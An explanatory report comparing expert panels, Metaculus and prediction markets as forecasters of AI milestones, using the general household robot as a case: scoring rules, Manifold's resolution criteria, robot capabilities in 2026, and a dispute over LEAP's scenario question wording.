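# Expert panels or prediction markets: which forecasts AI milestones better? The case of the household robot

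## What are expert panels, forecasting platforms and prediction markets?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given ability come mostly from surveys of experts and from online crowds of volunteers or traders. These forecasts can differ by years, even for nearly the same machine. A robot that does general household chores is a good case because it does not exist yet, so nobody can say whose date is right.

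In November 2025, volunteers on the website Metaculus had a median forecast of April 2032 for the arrival of a household robot. That figure is listed beside a related Metaculus question, *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022). A month later, traders on the website Manifold gave such a robot a 49% chance of arriving before 2030 in the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, so their median forecast was about the start of 2030. Adam Jonas, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, thought the technology needed about another decade, according to a comment under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

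These numbers come from different procedures. An expert panel is a survey. Metaculus pools probabilities that volunteers enter on its site. In a prediction market, people trade without having to state a probability, and readers infer one from the price.

### Expert panels

An expert panel is a group of people chosen for their knowledge of a field and asked for forecasts, once or repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the US public. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, is a series of surveys of published AI researchers that began in 2016. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions.

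Of these, LEAP best shows how a panel produces a forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. The organisers sought people a policymaker would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and experts gave written reasons for their forecasts. The subject changes from round to round, and a recent round covered robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

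Experts forecast, for example, what share of US work hours people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030. Each expert gives a 50th percentile, a number that the true value is equally likely to be above or below. On many questions, each expert also gives a 25th and a 75th percentile. The organisers then take the median, or middle, answer for each percentile. For work hours, the median forecast was 18% and the median 25th percentile was 9%, so the typical expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%.

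"The experts expect X" usually means that the median expert expects X. One extreme answer has little effect on a median, but a median also hides disagreement, and experts disagree widely about AI. A quarter of the LEAP experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than a tenth. Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and 49% to individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers.

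Readers also need to check what question the experts answered. For a question on whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, LEAP asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The first report presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a probability. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who is only guessing, so readers can't tell from the figure how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is. The Institute changed its wording after readers objected, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake.

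### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a website where volunteers post probabilities that the site combines and scores. Anyone can sign up without showing any expertise, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether and when the event has happened. Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the question closes, and many argue in the comments.

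Metaculus' headline figure is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. The Metaculus FAQ gives an example of how it moves. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their forecast. With thousands of forecasters, such arrivals and departures have little effect on the median, but the household robot question had 53. A listing beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) shows that its median was August 2032 in October 2025. A month later there were still 53 forecasters but the median had moved to April 2032, presumably because a few people had revised their forecasts.

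This constant revision is the main practical difference from a survey. A panel's median stays fixed after the survey closes until the organisers ask the same question again. The Community Prediction can change on the day a company demonstrates a new robot, if enough forecasters return to update their predictions.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, though people often call it a prediction market. Its forecasters don't trade, so there is no price, and they lose no money when they are wrong. They compete for accuracy scores, leaderboard places, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. Until late 2023, Metaculus mainly used a points system. According to its *Scores FAQ*, two newer scores have replaced it: the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with an uninformed guess such as 50%, and the Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Both average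 over the time a question is open, so a forecaster who is right early scores higher than one who is right only on the last day.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a household robot arrives before 2030 and nothing if it doesn't, and it sells for 40 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% expects the contract to pay 55 cents on average, and so buys it. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% sells, because 40 cents is more than the 30 cents they expect it to pay. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance. If they balance at 40 cents, people read the price as a 40% chance because the traders are jointly behaving as though that were the chance.

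A market price is only an approximate probability. Fees distort it, the price of a rarely traded contract can be out of date, and a dollar in 2030 is worth less than a dollar today. The price also weights traders by how much they stake, so one confident trader with a lot of money can outweigh fifty doubtful ones, whereas a survey median counts each expert once.

Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Manifold uses play money, so the 49% for the household robot comes from people who risked no cash. Real money gives traders a reason to look for wrong prices and avoid careless trades, and it attracts professionals. Play-money traders mostly gain standing on the site. But play-money markets are easy to open, so they exist for many odd or distant questions that would attract little real-money trading. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how prediction markets, once a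 niche pastime, grew into a business worth billions of dollars in 2026.

AI systems also trade in these markets alongside people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander also met the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Metaculus excludes bots from its Community Prediction by default, so that figure still reflects human forecasts, but software may substantially influence prices on Kalshi.

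### Superforecasters

Superforecasters fit neither description. Most of the people Murphy and colleagues count as superforecasters for LEAP were in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. The rest were top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The questions in both were largely geopolitical.

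This makes them a closed group, unlike the crowd on Metaculus, where a newcomer's forecast goes into the median. The organisers chose them for their forecasting record, regardless of whether they knew anything about AI or robotics. Having them answer the same questions as the experts lets researchers compare knowledge of a field with skill at forecasting. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to predicting progress in AI or robotics.

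### How forecasts are scored

The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. Suppose an event happened, and one source had given it 10% while another had given it 40%. The first source scores $(0.10 - 1)^2 = 0.81$ and the second $(0.40 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so both sources did worse here than a shrug would have, and the first did much worse. For a sense of what good looks like, the Community Prediction averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, according to Metaculus. A more elaborate aggregate, which gave extra weight to forecasters with good records, averaged 0.107.

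The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get the best result on average by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus shows how a simpler scheme can fail, using one that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a false 5% earns 0.80, so the scheme rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In the example above, the source that said 10% would get a Baseline score of −232 and the source that said 40% would get −32, while a flat 50% would get zero.

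Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Of the events to which a well-calibrated source gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Checking this takes many questions, because with only ten forecasts at 70%, five or nine of the events will often happen even if the source is perfectly calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. If half the events in a set happen, giving each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the likely events from the unlikely ones.

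A forecast of a date is a probability distribution over possible dates, and the year people quote is its median. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as an AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Those years assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50% (0.8 × 0.5), though this is approximate because multiplying two medians isn't strictly valid. On Metaculus, a date question can have an open upper end, so forecasters include the chance of a very late arrival in the same distribution. Median years from different sources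 may therefore not be directly comparable.

One way to score a date is to turn it into a yes-or-no forecast with a deadline. In November 2025 the Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability on a household robot before March 2029 and half on one before April 2032. Reading between those two points gives about 32% before 2030, against 49% on Manifold. If 2030 comes with no robot, Metaculus will score about 0.10 and Manifold 0.24. If the robot does arrive in time, the scores will be about 0.46 and 0.26. (The two sites' criteria may differ in detail, so this is an illustration more than a fair contest.)

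The other way is to score the whole probability distribution. Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the actual date. Suppose two people both have a median of 2032, but one spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2030 to the start of 2034 and the other from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037. If the robot arrives in 2033, the first person scores better, having put 25% on that year while the second put 10%. If it arrives in 2036, the first person scores very badly, having put no probability on that year. Metaculus adds a small floor to every forecast so that the penalty isn't infinite. A third measure, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one.

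None of these scores can show from one event which forecaster is better. If the true chance in the earlier example was 10%, the source that said 10% was exactly right, but the event would still happen one time in ten. That source would then score 0.81, worse than the 0.36 of the source that said 40%. The other nine times, it would score 0.01 against 0.16. Over many such events, it would average 0.09 and the other source 0.18, but anyone who saw only one case in which the event happened would pick the wrong source.

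Even a whole tournament may not show which of two groups forecasts better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots over a season of Metaculus questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much from question to question that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

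Another problem is that AI milestones tend to move together. If the whole field speeds up, a source that leaned towards early dates will look good on twenty questions at once, but those results provide far less evidence than twenty independent ones. Largely for this reason, Metaculus typically changes the weight of a tournament question that overlaps heavily with others. A simple tally of which source got more AI milestones right doesn't correct for this overlap.

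## What counts as a general household robot, and how close are today's machines?

The Metaculus question and the Manifold market have nearly the same title, and both are about the development of a "reliable and general household robot". Neither title mentions a sale, but other Metaculus questions do, including one about a robot that the public can buy and that can safely change a baby's diaper. The conditions below are Manifold's and may differ from those on Metaculus.

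### The Manifold criteria

Matthew Barnett created the Manifold market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* and wrote its resolution criteria. The robot must work autonomously in a variety of homes. It must avoid furniture and pets, get through doorways and hallways, cope with carpet, tile and hardwood, and handle glassware without breaking it. It must also manage "multi-level spaces", which presumably means stairs, and those would be hard for a robot on wheels.

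It then has to do "at least 5 of these complete chores", from a list with six entries:

- cleaning, such as vacuuming, mopping, dusting and tidying up
- laundry, including sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away
- dishwashing, by machine or by hand
- cooking, such as planning a meal, preparing ingredients, cooking and serving
- indoor plants, including watering, pruning and repotting
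- basic pet care, such as feeding, grooming and cleaning up

On a strict reading, each entry is one chore and the robot can skip only one, so a robot that can't cook has to repot the plants and look after the cat. On a lenient reading, vacuuming, mopping and dusting are separate chores, and a robot could reach five by cleaning alone. The word "complete" favours the strict reading. Traders in the comments seem to assume it, since they have argued over whether a robot that can't iron has mastered laundry.

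The robot also has to adapt to the people it works for, by learning their routines, following specific instructions and responding to spoken and unspoken cues.

The reliability condition requires results at least as good as most humans would achieve, in no more than about five times the average human time. Given full instructions, the robot may fail at most 5% of the time. Barnett defines a failure as an error that a human would have to fix for the chore to be even minimally satisfactory, so a towel on the floor counts but a slightly crooked one does not. The robot must also recognise electrical and fire hazards.

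Finally, independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes must show that users are satisfied. A company's own video wouldn't be enough. Barnett will judge this at his discretion, possibly after consulting experts.

The criteria don't cap the robot's price or require that anyone be able to buy it. One trader argued that satisfied users imply a robot for sale or lease. Another replied that people other than the developer can be satisfied users without owning the robot. On that reading, the market could resolve to YES after a successful trial of very expensive robots in a few dozen homes.

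A smaller Manifold market, *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, has rules closer to what a shopper would expect. The robot must be a humanoid that private households can buy at an advertised price. It must operate independently and do at least five listed tasks "out of the box" for an owner with no technical background. A robot could satisfy Barnett's criteria years before any company sold 100,000 like it.

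### Four events that headlines merge

News that "home robots have arrived" can refer to a demonstration, reliable autonomy in an unfamiliar home, a product on sale, or wide ownership.

A demonstration shows that a robot did something at least once. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, for instance, two humanoids from the US company Figure tidy a bedroom in two minutes. Viewers usually can't tell how many takes the company needed or how much it practised in that room, and sometimes they can't tell whether a person was steering. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* covered ten videos from robot makers, looking for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos had one, all from Figure. A fourth was partly labelled, five had no label, and one went unchecked.

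The Manifold market is about reliable autonomy in an unfamiliar home, which is much harder. One roboticist devised a set of robot "Olympics" tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, as a hard test. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence completed tasks he had thought would need a sense of touch. He had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone, he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But the robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI.

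A product can go on sale before it is reliably autonomous if the company has people to operate it remotely. It can also go on sale long afterwards. One Manifold trader argued that a robot capable of housework would earn more in a restaurant or shopping mall, so suppliers would serve businesses first and households might wait decades. Some forecasting questions are only about the sale, such as one on Metaculus (2024) about when US consumers will be able to get Tesla's humanoid.

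Wide ownership also depends on factories. A company can copy software at almost no cost, but it has to build every robot, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* The corresponding forecast, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), covers sales for domestic tasks. A robot doesn't have to be general to be widely owned, as robot vacuum cleaners show.

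### What robots could do in early 2026

For their February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape at each of six household chores, and rated progress on each chore on a five-level scale. No chore reached the top two levels, pilot deployment and production deployment. The lower three levels are "early research stage", where robots have shown only fragments of the task; "significant limits in lab", where they have shown individual skills under severe constraints; and "validated in lab", where they have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.

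| Chore | Status | Reliability | Speed | Transfer to new homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear for most systems | A sandwich took 2.5 times as long as a human needs | Not shown |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves | Within twice human time | Not shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done the whole job | From about 40% slower than a human to over four times slower | Some wiping and storing |
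| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag | About ten times slower | Not shown |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items like jeans | About five times slower for towels, ten or more for jeans | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow | New homes and new objects |

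These chores are mostly narrower than Barnett's. Rivière and Denain's laundry task covers only folding, not washing, drying or ironing. Their cooking task is closer to his, and robots do worst at it. In the best demonstrations, a human had already peeled and cut the ingredients, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. Figure's robot could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start the cycle, but it didn't handle forks or knives.

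Robots can already be very reliable when the objects are all alike. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. In homes, the objects and layout change as people buy new pans and move the furniture. Rivière and Denain therefore regard transfer, meaning success with objects and places that a robot hasn't met before, as the main bottleneck, and they warn against assuming it where nobody has shown it. They worry less about speed, since a robot that takes half an hour over the laundry still frees its owner to do something else. However, a robot that needs ten times as long as a human to fold jeans would exceed the time limit in the Manifold market.

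The best evidence of transfer in the review comes from Physical Intelligence. The company's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity. After the company trained the π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, robots using it tidied bedrooms and made beds in other homes. Robots using a later model, π0.6, folded the 50 unfamiliar items. The company built the newer π0.7 to follow instructions in unfamiliar places, including for kitchen tasks with several stages and various appliances.

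Robots still failed at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to a figure from Stanford's AI Index that circulated in April 2026 and was reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This figure and the 95% success rate on T-shirts can both be true, because a success rate depends on which tasks are tested and whether the robot had practised them.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

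The most informative home test of late 2026 came from the robot maker Figure. On 17 September, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its robots in without any new training. He also posted four hours of footage. The robots ran on a new model called Helix 2.5.

The fullest account of the rules is a Chinese-language report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, with no partial credit. It had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in the living room, and each towel had to end up fully folded in the basket. If a human stepped in for safety even once, the attempt failed. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in its training data for the three chores.

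The robot completed the whole chore in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested a version with the same hardware and chore-specific data but without the general pretraining, and it succeeded in only 9% of attempts. That pretraining used Index, Figure's large collection of data on how humans behave and handle objects. To gather such data, Figure had decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026).

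Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the test site. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate across 30 unfamiliar homes, with half as much chore-specific data. This is the most encouraging part of the result, because it suggests that general data about human behaviour can make up for a lack of data from a particular home.

The homes and objects were unfamiliar to the robot, but the chores were not. Figure had taught it to tidy, make beds and fold towels in other places, so the test doesn't show that it could learn a fourth chore by being told about it. The homes were rentals, presumably without the children, pets and half-finished meals of a lived-in house. The robot's speed was also uneven. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which it tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold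 four towels.

Figure's 56% can't be compared directly with the 95% that Barnett requires. Figure scored an attempt as a failure if one toy out of 15 was left on the floor, and many owners would call that room minimally satisfactory. The success rate would probably be higher under Barnett's definition, but the failure rate would have to fall from 44% to 5%. Figure also designed, ran and scored the test itself, so it isn't the independent evidence that the market requires.

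### Why long chores fail

Small error rates add up over a long chore. Suppose a chore has $n$ steps, the robot gets each one right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the chore. The chance of finishing is then $p^n$. For a chore of 20 steps,

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$$

A robot that is 99% reliable at each step fails at nearly one in five 20-step chores. To complete 95% of them, it needs to be about 99.74% reliable per step, or make one error in roughly 390 steps. Similarly, in Figure's living-room test, a robot that puts each toy away correctly 96% of the time will clear all 14 toys in about 56% of attempts, which happens to be Figure's overall success rate.

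A robot can be less reliable on a whole chore than on a single job. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) covers a model that the company Generalist announced in April 2026. For a job like folding boxes, 99% may be good enough to use in production. But if a household chore strings together 20 jobs of similar difficulty, a robot that succeeds at each one 99% of the time would complete the whole chore about 82% of the time.

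The formula underestimates how often a robot finishes a chore if it can notice and fix its mistakes. In one of Figure's videos, the robot missed its grip on the last item, changed its angle and tried again. Suppose a robot makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs half of them. Then 0.5% of steps fail for good, and the robot finishes 90% of 20-step chores. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes 98%, the same as a robot that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Robots may learn to recover from errors more easily than they learn to avoid them. Recovery helps with towels and toys, but less with a broken glass or, as Rivière and Denain note of cooking, with anything that depends on timing.

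Even with a 95% success rate, a robot that did five chores a day would need its owner's help about once every four days. At 56%, it would need help about twice a day.

A few videos also can't establish that a robot has reached 95%. A robot that fails at 5% of chores still has about a 5% chance of completing 59 in a row. A reviewer would therefore want to see about 59 straight successes, across a fair mix of chores and homes, to be confident that the true failure rate was below Barnett's 5% limit.

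### NEO and the remote operator

The best-known home humanoid on the market is NEO, from the US company 1X. The company lists it at $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge.

1X promised that its NEO robot would do a few things from the first day: open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. This teleoperation gets the chore done and produces data from which the robot can learn. It also lets a stranger see into the home, so 1X offers "no go" zones and can blur people's faces.

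The company has started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. It is unclear how many have shipped. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research paper from November, notes that makers of consumer humanoids have not disclosed their volumes. It also cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. A month earlier, an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), likewise described a robot controlled by a person in a VR headset.

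NEO's hardware seems to be ahead of its autonomy. According to Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, its hands have tendons, touch sensing, force control and water resistance, but it still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. A robot that needs an operator for most tasks is far from meeting the Manifold market's 5% limit, even if its owners are satisfied with the results. Selling thousands of them would bring a YES resolution closer only through the data the robots collect.

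Other companies have put off selling to households. The start-up Sunday was still alpha testing its home robot in early 2026. *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Figure as trying to solve the technical problem before it sells a consumer robot. Figure has a partnership that gives it access to video from 100,000 homes.

### How far the machines are from the criteria

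No robot has met all the conditions. Robots come closest on speed with simple items. Figure's and Physical Intelligence's robots take about five times as long as a human with towels, which is right at the limit. Robots are also fairly close on moving around. They can walk through unfamiliar furnished homes and work around beds and sofas, although the tasks in the 30-home test didn't include stairs, pets or fragile objects.

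Following instructions is partly solved, because robot makers can use existing language models that understand requests well. Learning a household's routines over weeks is further from being solved. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* treats remembering a home and its occupants' preferences as a task for future systems.

Today's robots are close to meeting the 5% failure limit with a few items in familiar conditions, such as T-shirts and napkins, but they are far from it for whole chores in unfamiliar homes, where the best figure from a large test is 56%. The evidence condition is also unmet, but if a robot were good enough, reviewers could document it within months.

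Of the requirements, the range of chores looks furthest from being met. Robots come nearest on tidying and folding, but these are only parts of two entries on Barnett's list, and the strict reading requires five complete entries. At least one of the five would have to be cooking or pet care. Robots had barely begun to cook in February, and the Epoch AI review didn't cover pets. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% gives some reason to expect fast gains in reliability on chores a robot has already learned, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon the same robot will also cook, iron and repot plants.

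## What do expert panels say about household robots?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP's expert panel on robotics before April 2026, probably after the round on AI research that closed in December 2025. The Institute mentions the robotics round in its summary of the April and May 2026 survey and in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), but gives none of the round's figures in either place. This report therefore can't compare LEAP's median dates for robots, their spread or the panelists' reasons with the crowd forecasts.

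LEAP's other forecasts can't fill the gap. The best known, the experts' median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, covers only mainly non-physical occupations, so an AI could meet that definition without being able to pick up an object.

Forecasts about AI in general don't show whether experts or superforecasters expect household robots first. In late 2025, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters where the two disagreed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By spring 2026, the superforecasters had the earlier median on two prominent questions. They expected artificial general intelligence in 2047, three years before the experts, and an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The experts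 have also underestimated progress on software. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a hard coding test in 2026 was 14%, and a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, that error is weak evidence about their robot forecasts, because physical tasks such as folding a fitted sheet pose different problems from coding.

### The robots in LEAP's three scenarios

Household robots appear in LEAP's first round, from the summer of 2025. One question described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and each description included robots among many other things.

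In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. They are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. In the moderate scenario, robots do the dishes as quickly as humans, according to a summary on Bayesian Investor, the blog of a superforecaster who took part. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most physical tasks and most cognitive ones.

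The question was about capability, so the robots did not have to be on sale. Computing could cost no more than a human professional's pay for the same amount of time, but there was no limit on the cost of the robot's body. Reliability typically meant doing at least as well as a professional, which is hard to reconcile with the robot in the slow scenario, which needs occasional guidance.

Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate. These figures are predictions of the panel's choices, but when the panel was launched, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented such figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves. That reading wrongly credits the experts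 with forecasting a 72% chance of a world in which robots do the dishes at human speed or better by the end of 2030.

### Was the slow scenario too fast?

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the question soon after the launch, mainly because even the slow scenario contained a great deal of progress. Panelists could not choose a slower scenario or "none of these". In a comment on the analysis by titotal, another writer on the forum, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

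The worry is that the slow scenario could anchor panelists' forecasts. If even the slowest scenario includes household robots, panelists may treat those robots as the minimum and raise their other expectations. One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best matching" covers any world slower than the slow scenario, so a panelist who expected no useful robots at all could still predict votes for "slow". Some panelists had the opposite complaint and thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

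The researcher's reply addresses the logic of the question but not the psychology. A panelist can know that "slow" includes stagnation and still be swayed by the description and its label. Wording can have enormous effects. In a survey the Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike. That case involved very small probabilities, which people handle badly, so it doesn't show that answers of 20% or 50% would shift nearly as much. A direct test would give half the panel scenarios with a lower floor and compare the answers. The Institute said it was including tests of framing in LEAP.

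Bouchard argued that even the "slow" scenario assumed too much progress in robotics in particular, citing a median Metaculus forecast of 2032 for a reliable, general household robot. Metaculus has a reputation for aggressive AI forecasts, so it looks odd for a "slow" scenario to have household robots by 2030. Bouchard also cited Adam Jonas's estimate that they would take about another decade.

Both comparisons are between forecasts about different robots. The Metaculus question has many conditions that the slow scenario lacks, as Bouchard acknowledged, and Jonas was also talking about a general-purpose machine. The robot in the slow scenario needs to make coffee and handle a dishwasher, slowly, in some homes, with help. A forecaster could consistently expect that robot in 2028 and the general-purpose one in 2035.

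Events have also favoured the scenario over its critic, and one in a thousand now looks far too low. By February 2026, Figure's robot could already load a dishwasher, though not with forks or knives. The robot in the scenario also has to unload the machine and work in more than one kitchen, but nearly five years remained. Software was improving quickly too. The slow scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced human eight hours. In May 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that one model could complete software tasks that take humans about three hours with 80% success.

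Bouchard's more general point still holds. The lowest of three options should describe less progress than most panelists expect, and the description of the robots probably didn't. The Institute could have avoided the problem by basing the slow scenario on roughly 2025 abilities, as another commenter suggested.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Bouchard also noticed that the Institute had reported predicted votes as though they were probabilities, and titotal examined the consequences. The published text made it seem that experts had estimated the chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described the figure as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. In the survey, experts predicted the percentage of panelists who would choose it.

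These quantities can be far apart even for someone who reasons perfectly. Titotal simplifies the choice to "rapid" or "not rapid" and imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel is fallible. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid". If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly choose "rapid". The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then

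$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

So this expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 36% chance of a vote for it. Reporting 36% as the chance of rapid progress would overstate the expert's belief by more than half.

The question about percentages of panelists adds another complication, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule, and few people would work it out in the middle of a long survey. If the numbers stay the same but 90% and 20% are the shares of the panel that would vote "rapid" in each case, the expert expects a share of 90% with probability 0.23 and a share of 20% with probability 0.77. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average, again 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

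Running the calculation backwards shows how little the published figure reveals. Suppose one expert answered 23% to the question exactly as asked, and expected the same voting shares as before. If $p$ is the expert's probability of rapid progress, then

$$0.90p + 0.20(1-p) = 0.23$$

and $p$ is only about 0.04. An expert who expected every panelist to vote correctly would give the same answer with $p = 0.23$. So would one who misread the question and entered a 23% probability of rapid progress.

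Many people probably misread the question. It was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted on the forum that he had misread it. Members of the public, who had less practice with such questions, answered the same one. The Institute had already dropped a different question, on students' use of AI, because too many people had misunderstood it.

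The Institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected its report and launch post, which now describe 23% as the share of LEAP panelists that the average expert thinks will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't show what each panelist had in mind, and titotal concludes that the results of this question will always need a caveat.

The Institute still defended asking about votes because it wants to find out which groups forecast accurately. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote gives researchers a number to score every forecast against. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, added that the format separates an expert's own views from those of the group. For example, it is useless to ask a panelist for his own verdict if he will call progress rapid whatever happens, but he may still predict his colleagues' verdict well, and the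 Institute can reward him for doing so.

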